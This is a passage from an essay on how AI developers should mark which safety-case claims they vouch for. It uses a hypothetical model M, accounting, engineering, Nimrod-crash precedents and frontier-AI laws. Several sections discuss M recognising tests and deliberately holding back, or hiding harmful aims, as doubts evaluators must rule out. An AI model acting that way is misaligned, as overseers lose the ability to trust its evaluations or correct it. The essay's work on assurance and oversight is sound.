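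AI developers also lack a way to measure materiality. A regulator could decide how much extra risk from withdrawing B would be material, if anyone could measure that risk. Auditors can settle a disagreement about a company's stock by counting it, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that M recognises its tests.

Accounting errors are also easier to combine, because they are all measured in the same currency. But how much a doubt matters in a safety case depends on the rest of the argument. For example, how much B matters depends on whether A (no ability to commit sabotage) still holds.

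American regulators warn that an accounting error can be material even if it is small in percentage terms, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Small errors can also matter in AI safety, where many conclusions depend on which side of a threshold a model falls. Anthropic's estimate of how much Mythos 5.2 sped up its research was so close to the threshold that a fairly small error could have reversed the conclusion.

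Accounts describe a period that has ended, whereas M's top claim is a prediction that could become false if M's tools or users change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when key assumptions fail.

### Do readers understand the limits?

Experiments suggest that explaining an auditor's role doesn't necessarily correct readers' expectations. Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott reported an experiment in 2012 with German auditors, financial analysts and students. Some participants read a full audit report that explained what managers and auditors were responsible for, and others read only the opinion. The auditors disagreed with the analysts and students about auditors' responsibilities, and the explanations didn't reduce the disagreement.

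Readers do react to warnings about particular items. In a 2014 study by Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and Christopher Wolfe, non-professional investors were more likely to change their investment decision when information about a difficult estimate came from the auditor than when the same information appeared in management's notes. The effect was smaller when the auditor added a paragraph about how it had resolved the matter. M's developer might likewise alarm readers if it disclosed its doubts about B without explaining why the conclusion still held.

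A warning can also distract readers from everything else. Louis-Philippe Sirois, Jean Bédard and Palash Bera (2018) tracked people's eyes as they read accounts. Readers found notes faster and paid them more attention when the auditor had flagged them. When the auditor flagged several matters, readers paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. If M's developer flags only B, readers may spend their time on B and overlook D, which matters more.

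These experiments were about accounts, and many readers of safety cases are specialists. A bounded statement is also harder to understand, because readers have to see why a conclusion still holds when the developer withdraws one of the claims behind it. None of the three experiments tested whether readers can do this.

### Approving, accepting and reviewing science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses different words for different degrees of endorsement. Its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the much longer report it summarizes, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't agreed on every line. The scientists who wrote the chapters remain responsible for them. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, governments approved a summary of about 30 pages and accepted a report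 of more than 2,000.

Scientists attend the approval meeting to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, and the summary cites the relevant sections. A developer's executives could similarly approve a system card's summary line by line and accept the rest, with named teams responsible for each section. This would be more informative than putting the company's name on everything equally.

But approval by the IPCC carries weight partly because it requires agreement between governments with very different interests in climate policy, such as Saudi Arabia and the Maldives. A sentence they both approve has survived some hostile reading. A company's executives, by contrast, mostly share an interest in releasing the model. The IPCC also relies largely on published research by outside scientists, whereas a developer produces much of its own evidence and keeps some of it confidential.

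The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, limit an endorsement differently. They send draft reports to outside reviewers and later publish the reviewers' names. A notice beside the names says that the reviewers weren't asked to endorse the conclusions or recommendations and didn't see the final draft. Separate overseers check that the report's committee carefully considered the reviewers' comments. The committee and the Academies take full responsibility for the final text.

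System cards could use a similar notice when they name outside testers. Without one, readers may mistake a list of respected organisations for endorsements. But the notice wouldn't give the card the authority of an Academies report, because the Academies screen their committee members for conflicts of interest, while a developer that vouches for its model also profits from it.

### What authors owe for their co-authors' work

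Co-authors of scientific papers used to have vaguer duties. If part of a paper turned out to be fabricated, a co-author could explain that somebody else had done that part. In 2013 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tightened its definition of an author. Authors must answer for their own work and be able to identify who did the other parts. They should have confidence in their co-authors' integrity, and they must agree to ensure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

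An author can therefore have a duty towards a claim they haven't personally checked. M's developer could likewise promise, without vouching for B, to investigate any serious challenge to its work on B and publish what it found. This would make it harder to use "We don't vouch for this" as an excuse for ignoring a problem.

Brundage and colleagues use a looser arrangement in their 48-author paper. They explain in a note that, for everyone except Miles Brundage, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". This is honest and suits a paper that covers so many subjects, but readers can't tell which claims the other 47 authors support. A safety case needs to be more specific, because an author might not endorse a claim that the case depends on.

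The medical editors also don't allow chatbots to be authors, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments have the same problem. Anthropic can publish Claude's opinion of a draft, but a person or the company has to answer for that opinion if it is wrong.

### The engineer who seals the whole project

In the United States, a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for plans by putting a personal seal on them. Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, one engineer may coordinate an entire project and seal its documents, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed it. The coordinating engineer therefore doesn't have to be an expert in foundations, wiring and ventilation.

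The weak point is often where two people's work meets. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the ceiling on the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the connections beneath the upper walkway. The engineers approved drawings that showed the change, but they had left the design of the connections to the fabricator, and nobody calculated whether the connections could carry the load.

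At the time, Missouri law made an engineer who sealed any of the plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless the engineer attached a signed statement that specified which documents the seal covered and disclaimed the rest. A court upheld the state's discipline of the two engineers in charge. Of these precedents, the Missouri rule is the closest to a bounded statement, because it let engineers exclude parts of a project but held them responsible for everything they didn't exclude.

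Such a rule would have removed much of the guesswork in the dispute over Opus 4, but it would be difficult to apply to AI. No licence shows that someone is qualified to vouch that a model has no harmful aims, and no building code sets the margin of safety. The interfaces are also harder to define. An engineer can calculate how much load one part of a building puts on another, but the team that tests M's abilities and the team that tests its aims may both depend on D without either being responsible for it.

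### How the Nimrod safety case won approval

Engineering standards and outside advice didn't prevent the loss of the Nimrod aircraft XV230 on 2 September 2006. A fire broke out soon after it refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, and within minutes the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry.

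Haddon-Cave thought fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and had no doubt that a hot pipe ignited it. BAE Systems, one of the companies he criticised, maintained that the cause would "never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the summary of findings in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups.

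Leaving a hazard open can be honest, because the next team then knows that more work is needed. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had properly completed its task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The Ministry's team failed to read the company's reports carefully and later rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

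QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes. It never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the most important handover meeting, and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off the reports without reading them or approved of someone else doing so. QinetiQ later commissioned its own review of the criticisms. GovCon Wire (2010) reported that the company created the post of Group Safety Director on that review's recommendation.

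British defence procedures have distinguished several kinds of approval for a safety case report. Agreeing a report means accepting that it fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. Endorsing it means asserting that it meets policy and good practice, and authorising it means allowing its release and accepting responsibility. These distinctions are useful, but QinetiQ could not honestly have given even the first kind of approval based on reports it hadn't read.

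Everyone involved also tended to assume that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In his later speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had raised no alarm. The Nimrod's record was far longer than the uneventful weeks that reassured METR about Opus 4.6, yet the aircraft still had a fatal flaw, which people missed partly because they had become used to the warning signs.

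Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, with their workings visible from the outside, like the Pompidou Centre's. He also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to Military Aviation Authority (2014). Anthropic has since chosen a similar name for its risk reports.

Careful reading would have helped more with the Nimrod than it might with M. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Anyone could have inspected the pipe, whereas a reviewer could read every page of M's safety case and still not know whether the model had hidden its aims. But a reviewer can at least find out which claims the developer has left unresolved. The Nimrod kept flying even though BAE Systems had marked H73 as unresolved in its own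 work.

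## How should a safety case mark the standing of each claim?

A safety case should give each claim a status label and record what happens to the conclusion if the claim fails. A label alone isn't enough. BAE Systems marked the Nimrod's hazard H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", but those labels didn't show whether the aircraft's safety depended on H73 or who had to settle the question.

AI developers seldom publish even a list of their claims. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to extract one from OpenAI's roughly 60-page card for GPT-5. Two annotators looked for claims, then spent about ten hours in meetings with a third expert to agree on a list of 74. From these, the team worked backwards to 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. Twenty-nine claims concerned the requirement on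 chemical and biological capabilities, while only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair". OpenAI could have made this list more easily, since its staff knew which claims they meant to make.

### Marks that engineers already use

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, sets out the rules. Rectangles contain claims, which the notation calls goals, and circles refer to evidence. Arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it. The arrows can't form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

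A hollow diamond under a rectangle marks an undeveloped goal, a claim the author has deliberately left unsupported. M's developer could draw B (no harmful aims) this way. Readers would see that the argument stops there, but not whether the developer ran out of time or doubts the claim.

An oval marks an assumption, which the author states without support. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim. If M's developer put D (the tests reflect real use) in an oval beside the top claim, D would apply to both the route through A (no ability to commit sabotage) and the route through B. The developer would then be asserting the top claim only on the assumption that D is true.

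Large safety cases come in modules, and an "away goal" lets an author use a claim whose supporting argument is in another module. M's safety case might rely on the company's security case for the claim that thieves can't steal the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card relies on the February risk report in much the same way.

When an author draws two lines of argument under one claim in GSN, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats both as necessary. A trained reader who saw A and B side by side would conclude that the top claim needs both. M's developer means that either is enough, and would have to say so in words.

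Software tools can record more distinctions with OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, a standard format from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. Version 2.3 is the approved one, and version 2.4 has been in beta since September. OMG lists six states for a claim, which M's developer could use as follows:

- **Asserted:** the developer states A, and readers can expect a supporting argument.
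- **Needs support:** the developer states B and declares that it needs more evidence or argument.
- **Assumed:** the developer takes D to be true without arguing for it.
- **Axiomatic:** the claim needs no argument, for example that M either has harmful aims or doesn't.
- **Defeated:** counter-evidence has refuted the claim, as it would refute A if M completed a sabotage task in a later test.
- **As cited:** the claim takes its state from a claim elsewhere that it cites.

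The "as cited" state could let readers notice when an old verdict, such as the "very low" rating in Anthropic's July card for Opus 5, goes out of date. A tool that had stored that rating as a citation could have flagged the change.

The default state is "asserted", so an author who does not choose a state asserts the claim. Readers of system cards similarly assume that the developer asserts any claim not marked otherwise. None of the six states means "we report this work accurately but do not vouch for what it seems to show", which is what M's developer wants to say about B.

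### Marks for doubt

An author may also need to mark doubt about a step in the argument. In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for confidence in that reasoning. They connected the two with assurance claim points, small black rectangles on the diagram's links. In M's case, a rectangle on the link between the 200 failed tasks and A could lead to a separate argument that the tasks were realistic and that M was trying. This keeps the main argument short and shows readers which step needs defending.

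Defeaters, the specific objections that reviewers look for under Assurance 2.0, can also go on the record. Barrett and colleagues describe three types, all of which could apply to A:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which M completes a sabotage task.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the scoring script counted successes as failures.
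- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. M may have failed all 200 tasks because it recognised the test and held back.

Recording the type is useful because each type calls for a different response. The developer can fix a scoring script in an afternoon, but scoring the same results again won't resolve a suspicion that M held back.

Authors can draw such challenges in the current version of GSN. A machine-readable version of the notation from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, allows a defeater to challenge any element of the argument, including an assumption. It has separate properties for "defeated" and "in doubt".

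Some doubts remain after everyone has done what they can. Assurance 2.0 sorts these residual doubts into doubts about the logic, about the evidence, and about steps that are valid in form but may not hold where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding contextual doubt, which comes from outside events that the developer can't control. For instance, customers might connect M to more powerful tools than it was tested with.

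### Wording and context

The wording of a claim affects what would make a developer withdraw it. Lee and colleagues distinguish several types of claim. An absolute claim states that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, and a marginal claim states that it is at least as safe as another system. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as certain users or data. A capability-limited claim depends on something the system can't do, either because engineers have blocked it or because the model lacks the ability.

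M's top claim is absolute, and A depends on M's lack of ability. If the developer argued instead that M is blocked from the systems it would need to sabotage, an engineer could test the block directly, and the claim would fail as soon as someone removed it. A marginal claim that M is no riskier than an older model would depend on whether the developer still vouched for its assessment of the older model.

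Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring and decisions after release. The studies also often compared a system with a baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Lee and colleagues recommend that every safety case state what would trigger a reassessment.

Readers also need to know how much a claim has been checked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard record of an evaluation's context. It covers who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also includes obsolescence criteria, which are changes that would make the results out of date, such as substantial retraining or a new use.

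They scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully the authors disclosed this information. The average was 1.25 out of 2 for what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how developers had chosen and paid the evaluators. The scores measure only disclosure, so an author who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could get full marks for review. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic would probably have scored better than most of these reports, because METR disclosed its access, its payment policy and Anthropic's veto over publication.

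### A register for model M

These tools could all contribute to a claim register, a table showing the standing of each claim that matters to the conclusion. The register, rule and wording that follow are proposals, not part of any existing standard. The register uses five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Nearest existing mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vouched for | The developer accepts responsibility for having adequate grounds | "Asserted" in SACM, with a supporting argument |
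| Assumed | The developer uses the claim without supporting it | An assumption in GSN or SACM |
| Unchecked | Nobody has investigated the claim properly | An undeveloped goal in GSN, or "needs support" in SACM |
| Disputed | Informed people have examined the claim and disagree | A challenge in GSN |
| Reported only for information | The developer describes the work accurately and draws no conclusion from it | None |

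M's completed register might look like this. The evidence and limits are invented.

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Who checked it | What depends on it | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** releasing M carries a low risk of catastrophic sabotage | Vouched for, on condition C | A and D | The chief executive, after an outside review | The decision to release M | Failure of A, C or D |
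| **A:** M lacks the ability | Vouched for | M failed 200 sabotage tasks, and failed again after training on similar ones | A contractor ran the tasks; the developer rescored them | The top claim | M completes any covert sabotage task |
| **B:** M has no harmful aims | Disputed | Audits found no such aims | Two internal teams, which disagree about the methods | Nothing, while B is merely unproven | Not vouched for; evidence of harmful aims would reopen D |
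| **C:** customers use M with tools no more powerful than those in the tests | Assumed | None | Nobody | A, and so the top claim | A customer connects M to more powerful tools |
| **D:** the tests reflect how M behaves in use | Vouched for | M behaved the same way in tests and in matching real work, and when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test | An outside reviewer with access to M's internal activity | A, and so the top claim | Awareness of a test affects M's choices in more than 20 per cent of transcripts |

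C wasn't among the four claims in M's original safety case. The developer could have found it by asking what could make A false in use even if every test had been run properly. M failed the tasks with certain tools, and nobody knows what it could do with better ones. The developer had been relying on C without stating it, and would probably have noticed this when trying to fill in the last column for A.

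When setting the limits in that column, the developer has to decide whether it is vouching that M can't carry out covert sabotage or that M rarely succeeds at it. A single success would refute the first claim, but one success in several hundred attempts would still be compatible with a success rate below 1.5 per cent. The 20 per cent limit for D is arbitrary, but it at least commits the developer to a figure.

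B's entry distinguishes between an unproven claim and a false one. The top claim doesn't need proof that M has good aims, but if M had harmful aims, it would have a motive to hold back on tests, and D would be much harder to believe. The developer can therefore disclaim B only if its evidence for D would still be good even if B were false. That is why the developer trained M on similar tasks and suppressed its signs of recognising a test, instead of trusting M to do its best.

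A real register would be longer but wouldn't need an entry for every finding. Khuu and colleagues note that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages. The developer could list the claims in its main argument and any others that readers might mistake for support, and state that it reports everything else only for information.

### The dependency rule

A register full of honest labels can still have an unsupported conclusion at the top. To prevent this, the developer could follow one rule:

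If the developer does not vouch for a claim, either the conclusion must still hold without it, or the developer must state the claim as a condition of the conclusion.

To test whether the conclusion depends on any claim it doesn't vouch for, the developer deletes all such claims at once and checks whether the conclusion still follows. Deleting them one at a time can miss a dependence, because the conclusion may survive the loss of either of two claims but not both.

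B passes this test because A, C and D are enough without it. The developer has to lower its stated confidence, to 90 per cent on the earlier figures, and this lower confidence must still be enough for the decision. If A fails later, the developer can't rely on B without first resolving the dispute and vouching for B.

C fails the test because, without C, the results for A may not apply to M in use. The developer doesn't vouch for C, so it has to name C as a condition and say that the risk is low provided that customers use M with tools no more powerful than those in the tests. This condition is useful because customers know which tools they have connected and can act on it.

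D would also fail the test if the developer stopped vouching for it. Under the rule, the developer could then say, "If our tests reflect how M behaves in use, the risk is low." But customers can't check that condition, and the developer can't vouch for it either. The sentence may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to release M. If the developer can't vouch for D, it should say that it has no verdict.

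The rule can't protect a developer that argues in a circle. Suppose the developer argued that M is too weak to fool its tests, then used those tests to show that M is weak. A and D would then depend on each other, and both might be labelled "vouched for". The column showing what depends on each claim would make the loop visible. GSN forbids such loops, and Barrett and colleagues include circularity in their checklist for reviewers.

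### Two statements about M

Most readers won't study the register, so the developer also needs a short statement. An adequate one could read:

> We conclude that releasing M carries a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, provided customers use it with tools no more powerful than those in our tests. We vouch for this conclusion and for the two claims it depends on: that M lacks the ability to carry out such sabotage, and that our tests reflect how M behaves in use. The claim about our tests was the hardest to judge. We looked for harmful aims in M and found none, but our specialists disagree about whether they would have found subtle ones. We do not vouch for the claim that M has no harmful aims, and our conclusion does not depend on it. Leaving it out nearly doubles our doubt about the argument, but that doubt is still within the limit we set before testing. We will withdraw the conclusion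 if M completes any covert sabotage task, or if awareness of a test affects its choices in more than 20 per cent of transcripts. If we find evidence of harmful aims, we will reassess our tests before relying on them again.

The developer could instead publish this evasive statement about the same model and the same evidence:

> Based on a comprehensive assessment of several complementary lines of evidence about M's capabilities and aims, we believe that M poses a low overall risk. We found no evidence of harmful aims. Our results may not fully reflect M's behaviour in deployment. Individual findings involve expert judgement, and readers should not rely on any of them alone. We will keep monitoring M and update our assessment as needed.

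| Subject | In the adequate statement, the developer… | In the evasive statement, the developer… |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | names the harm and the condition about tools | mentions only "overall risk" and gives no condition |
| Support | names A and D as the claims it depends on | doesn't explain whether it needs both lines of evidence or only one |
| Harmful aims | reports the search, the dispute and the effect on its confidence | reports only that it found nothing |
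| Tests | vouches for D | withdraws D in passing |
| Future evidence | names two results that would end the claim | promises to update "as appropriate" |

Every sentence in the evasive statement could be true. The most damaging one is the warning that results "may not fully reflect behaviour in deployment", which withdraws D even though it sounds like ordinary caution. Without D, the developer has no support for "low". The general warning about expert judgement likewise withdraws every other finding.

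The sentence about harmful aims misleads in a different way. The developer can honestly say that it looked for harmful aims and found none. But readers will probably take this as support for B, because they can't see that the developer's own specialists disagree about what the search could have found.

If the doubt that remains without B had exceeded its limit, the adequate statement would have required the developer to resolve the dispute about B, find better evidence for A or D, or delay the release.

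### Boilerplate

Companies may copy the same labels from one card to the next until nobody thinks about them. Of the 20 existing reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 acknowledged limitations, but mostly in general terms that didn't relate to particular choices of method. Labels could easily become just as generic.

The withdrawal column is harder to fill with boilerplate, because readers can compare a figure such as 20 per cent with the next set of results. A register that stays the same while the measurements change is a warning sign. Making "unchecked" the default label, where SACM uses "asserted", would also help. Claims that a hurried team hadn't thought about would then be labelled as unchecked instead of appearing as assurances.

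The dependency rule discourages companies from leaving every claim "unchecked", as a cautious legal department might. Each unchecked claim that the conclusion needs must be stated as a condition of that conclusion, so a company that vouched for nothing would have to publish a heavily qualified verdict.

### Disagreement about what depends on what

Whether the conclusion depends on B is a matter of judgement, and the developer has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby would probably challenge M's register on this point, since they think a conclusion supported by two legs needs both.

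The developer can also vouch for its claim about whether the conclusion depends on B. To test that claim, it could delete B from the safety case and give the rest to two reviewers who have never seen the work on B. If they accept the conclusion, that is some evidence that the conclusion doesn't need B. If they ask what the developer knows about M's aims, the argument probably depends on B. If the reviewers disagree, the developer should assume the conclusion needs B, because disclaiming a claim that the conclusion needs is worse than doing some unnecessary work on it.

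Outsiders are better placed to do this. Barrett and colleagues describe an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. But even good reviewers can miss a dependency nobody has thought of, as M's developer at first missed C. A register that looks complete might make them less likely to search for one.

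A disagreement about one dependency, even if it were never resolved, would be narrower than the dispute over Claude Opus 4, in which the two sides first had to work out which part of the card mattered.

### Readers who see only the headline

Most people will hear only that M is "low risk", perhaps from a news report, and the experiments on audit reports suggest that longer explanations won't necessarily correct their expectations. The developer should therefore write the first sentence of its statement for people who read nothing else.

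The condition about tools belongs in the same sentence as the verdict because a reader who misses it may use M in a way the verdict doesn't cover. The disclaimer about B can wait until the third paragraph. The company's conclusion doesn't depend on B, so a reader who misses the disclaimer will still understand the conclusion correctly.

A journalist can still quote only the part of the sentence before the comma. They might keep one short condition, but they almost certainly won't keep five. A company that needs five conditions to call its model low risk should choose a different headline, such as "We have not reached a verdict on M".

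## What can a developer be held to when it publishes a safety claim?

In the United States, a developer has to be honest about the grounds for a safety claim more than it has to be right. If M's developer calls M low risk, it can be held liable if that verdict was misleading when published. Harm that M causes later doesn't by itself break any of the new state laws on frontier AI. No court appears to have applied these laws to a system card yet, so nobody knows exactly how much a developer must disclose about a doubtful claim such as B (no harmful aims).

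### Three state bans on misleading statements

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that train frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

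AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full Act, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. This definition would probably cover M's top claim, which is about catastrophic sabotage, but it would not cover a claim that M rarely damages a customer's files.

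The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely thought M was harmless because it was polite in conversation would meet the first condition but not the second, so the exception wouldn't apply. Legislators added this exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalties apply only to large developers. The Act doesn't define "misleading" or specify who has to prove that a statement was reasonable.

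A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They can avoid it in interviews, but when a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. A summary can still leave a lot out. M's developer would have to summarise its search for harmful aims, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to report that its specialists disagree about the search, or to list the claims it vouches for.

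New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The ban and its exception in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are almost word for word the same as California's. The National Law Review describes a narrower ban, apparently from the original version, on "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act. That wording would have protected a developer that was honest but careless, but the amended wording does not.

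Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and it makes one large addition.

### What an Illinois auditor has to conclude

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The auditor's payment can't depend on those results, and neither the auditor nor the developer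 may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor doesn't have to conclude that any model is safe. If M's developer followed its own framework but reached a bad verdict on M's safety, the auditor could still find that the developer had substantially complied. Someone who hears that the company passed an independent safety audit could easily assume that the auditor had found its models safe.

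But the audit may examine safety claims more closely than this suggests, because the section the auditor checks also bans misleading statements. To find that the developer complied with that ban, the auditor arguably has to ask what grounds the developer had for calling M low risk. It is unclear how far the auditor should go, because Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and frontier AI still largely lacks these.

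A claim register like M's would give the auditor specific claims to check. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A register in a standard format such as SACM would suit that purpose.

### Model reports in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms, for example to public health and safety. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

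A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. That description is close to the column in M's register that lists what would lead the developer to withdraw each claim. Condition C, that customers use M with tools no more powerful than those in the tests, would belong there. But the company writes the report for a regulator, and the public may get only a summary.

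| Law | In force | Statements it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
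| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in response to the Commission's requests | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The word "incomplete" could matter a great deal, because a developer that left the dispute about B out of its answer to the Commission would find it easier to argue that the answer wasn't misleading than that it was complete.

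### When a sincere opinion misleads

A verdict of "low risk" is at least partly an opinion, and American law treats opinions differently from facts. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a public share offering that "we believe" its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

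The funds relied on Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the document a company files to register its shares. A company is liable if that document contains an untrue statement of material fact, or leaves out a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The funds lost their claim that the company had made untrue statements of fact. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". Someone who says the second admits that they could be wrong, so a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be mistaken. A stated opinion is untrue if the speaker doesn't hold it. A company can also be liable for a false fact inside an opinion, for example if a chief executive says she believes her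 company's televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" and the company has no such technology.

The funds' argument about omissions was more successful. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company seriously looked into the law. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the opinion can mislead even though the company sincerely holds it.

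This doesn't oblige a company to disclose every doubt. If one junior lawyer objected to a practice and six senior colleagues approved it, leaving out the objection wouldn't make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. Courts must also read an opinion together with its hedges and disclaimers. An investor who sues must identify specific facts that the company left out about what it did or knew. The Court added that a company can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion is.

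The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider the omissions properly, without deciding whether Omnicare had misled its investors. The funds had alleged, among other things, that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk.

### From share offerings to system cards

The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting Section 11 of the Securities Act, and its reading doesn't bind a California court interpreting SB 53. Unlike Section 11, which expressly covers omissions and can make a company liable for an innocent mistake, SB 53 refers only to false or misleading statements and excuses a reasonable mistake. A judge in a Section 11 case asks what a reasonable investor would understand, but system cards have readers ranging from regulators to hobbyists, and no court has decided whose understanding counts.

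Much of the reasoning should still apply. The majority drew on the general law of misrepresentation, which isn't limited to shares. It quoted an English judge who wrote in 1884 that when one side knows the facts best, its stated opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. M's developer fits that description, since outsiders can't repeat most of its tests. A system card that serves as a legally required report is also a formal document, so readers can expect more than a casual guess. Justice Antonin Scalia read the older law differently and would have limited liability for omissions to speakers who intended to deceive.

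The comparison is weakest on industry custom, which the Court expects readers to take into account. Most people expect a careful company to ask its lawyers before it claims to obey the law, but nobody has a settled expectation of what a company does before it claims that a model has no harmful aims. A developer could argue that reasonable readers know these methods are immature, and that "we believe" gave them little assurance.

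*Omnicare* applies directly if a developer repeats its safety verdict when it registers shares. General warnings about AI are common in company filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that 43 per cent of American public companies mentioned AI risks in their annual reports for 2024, up from 4 per cent for 2020, but that many of the disclosures were generic.

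A generic warning about a problem may not protect a company that already knows the problem exists. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it knew this had already happened. A developer that writes "our results may not fully reflect M's behaviour" could face a similar complaint if it already has good evidence that they don't.

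### Evidence before advertising

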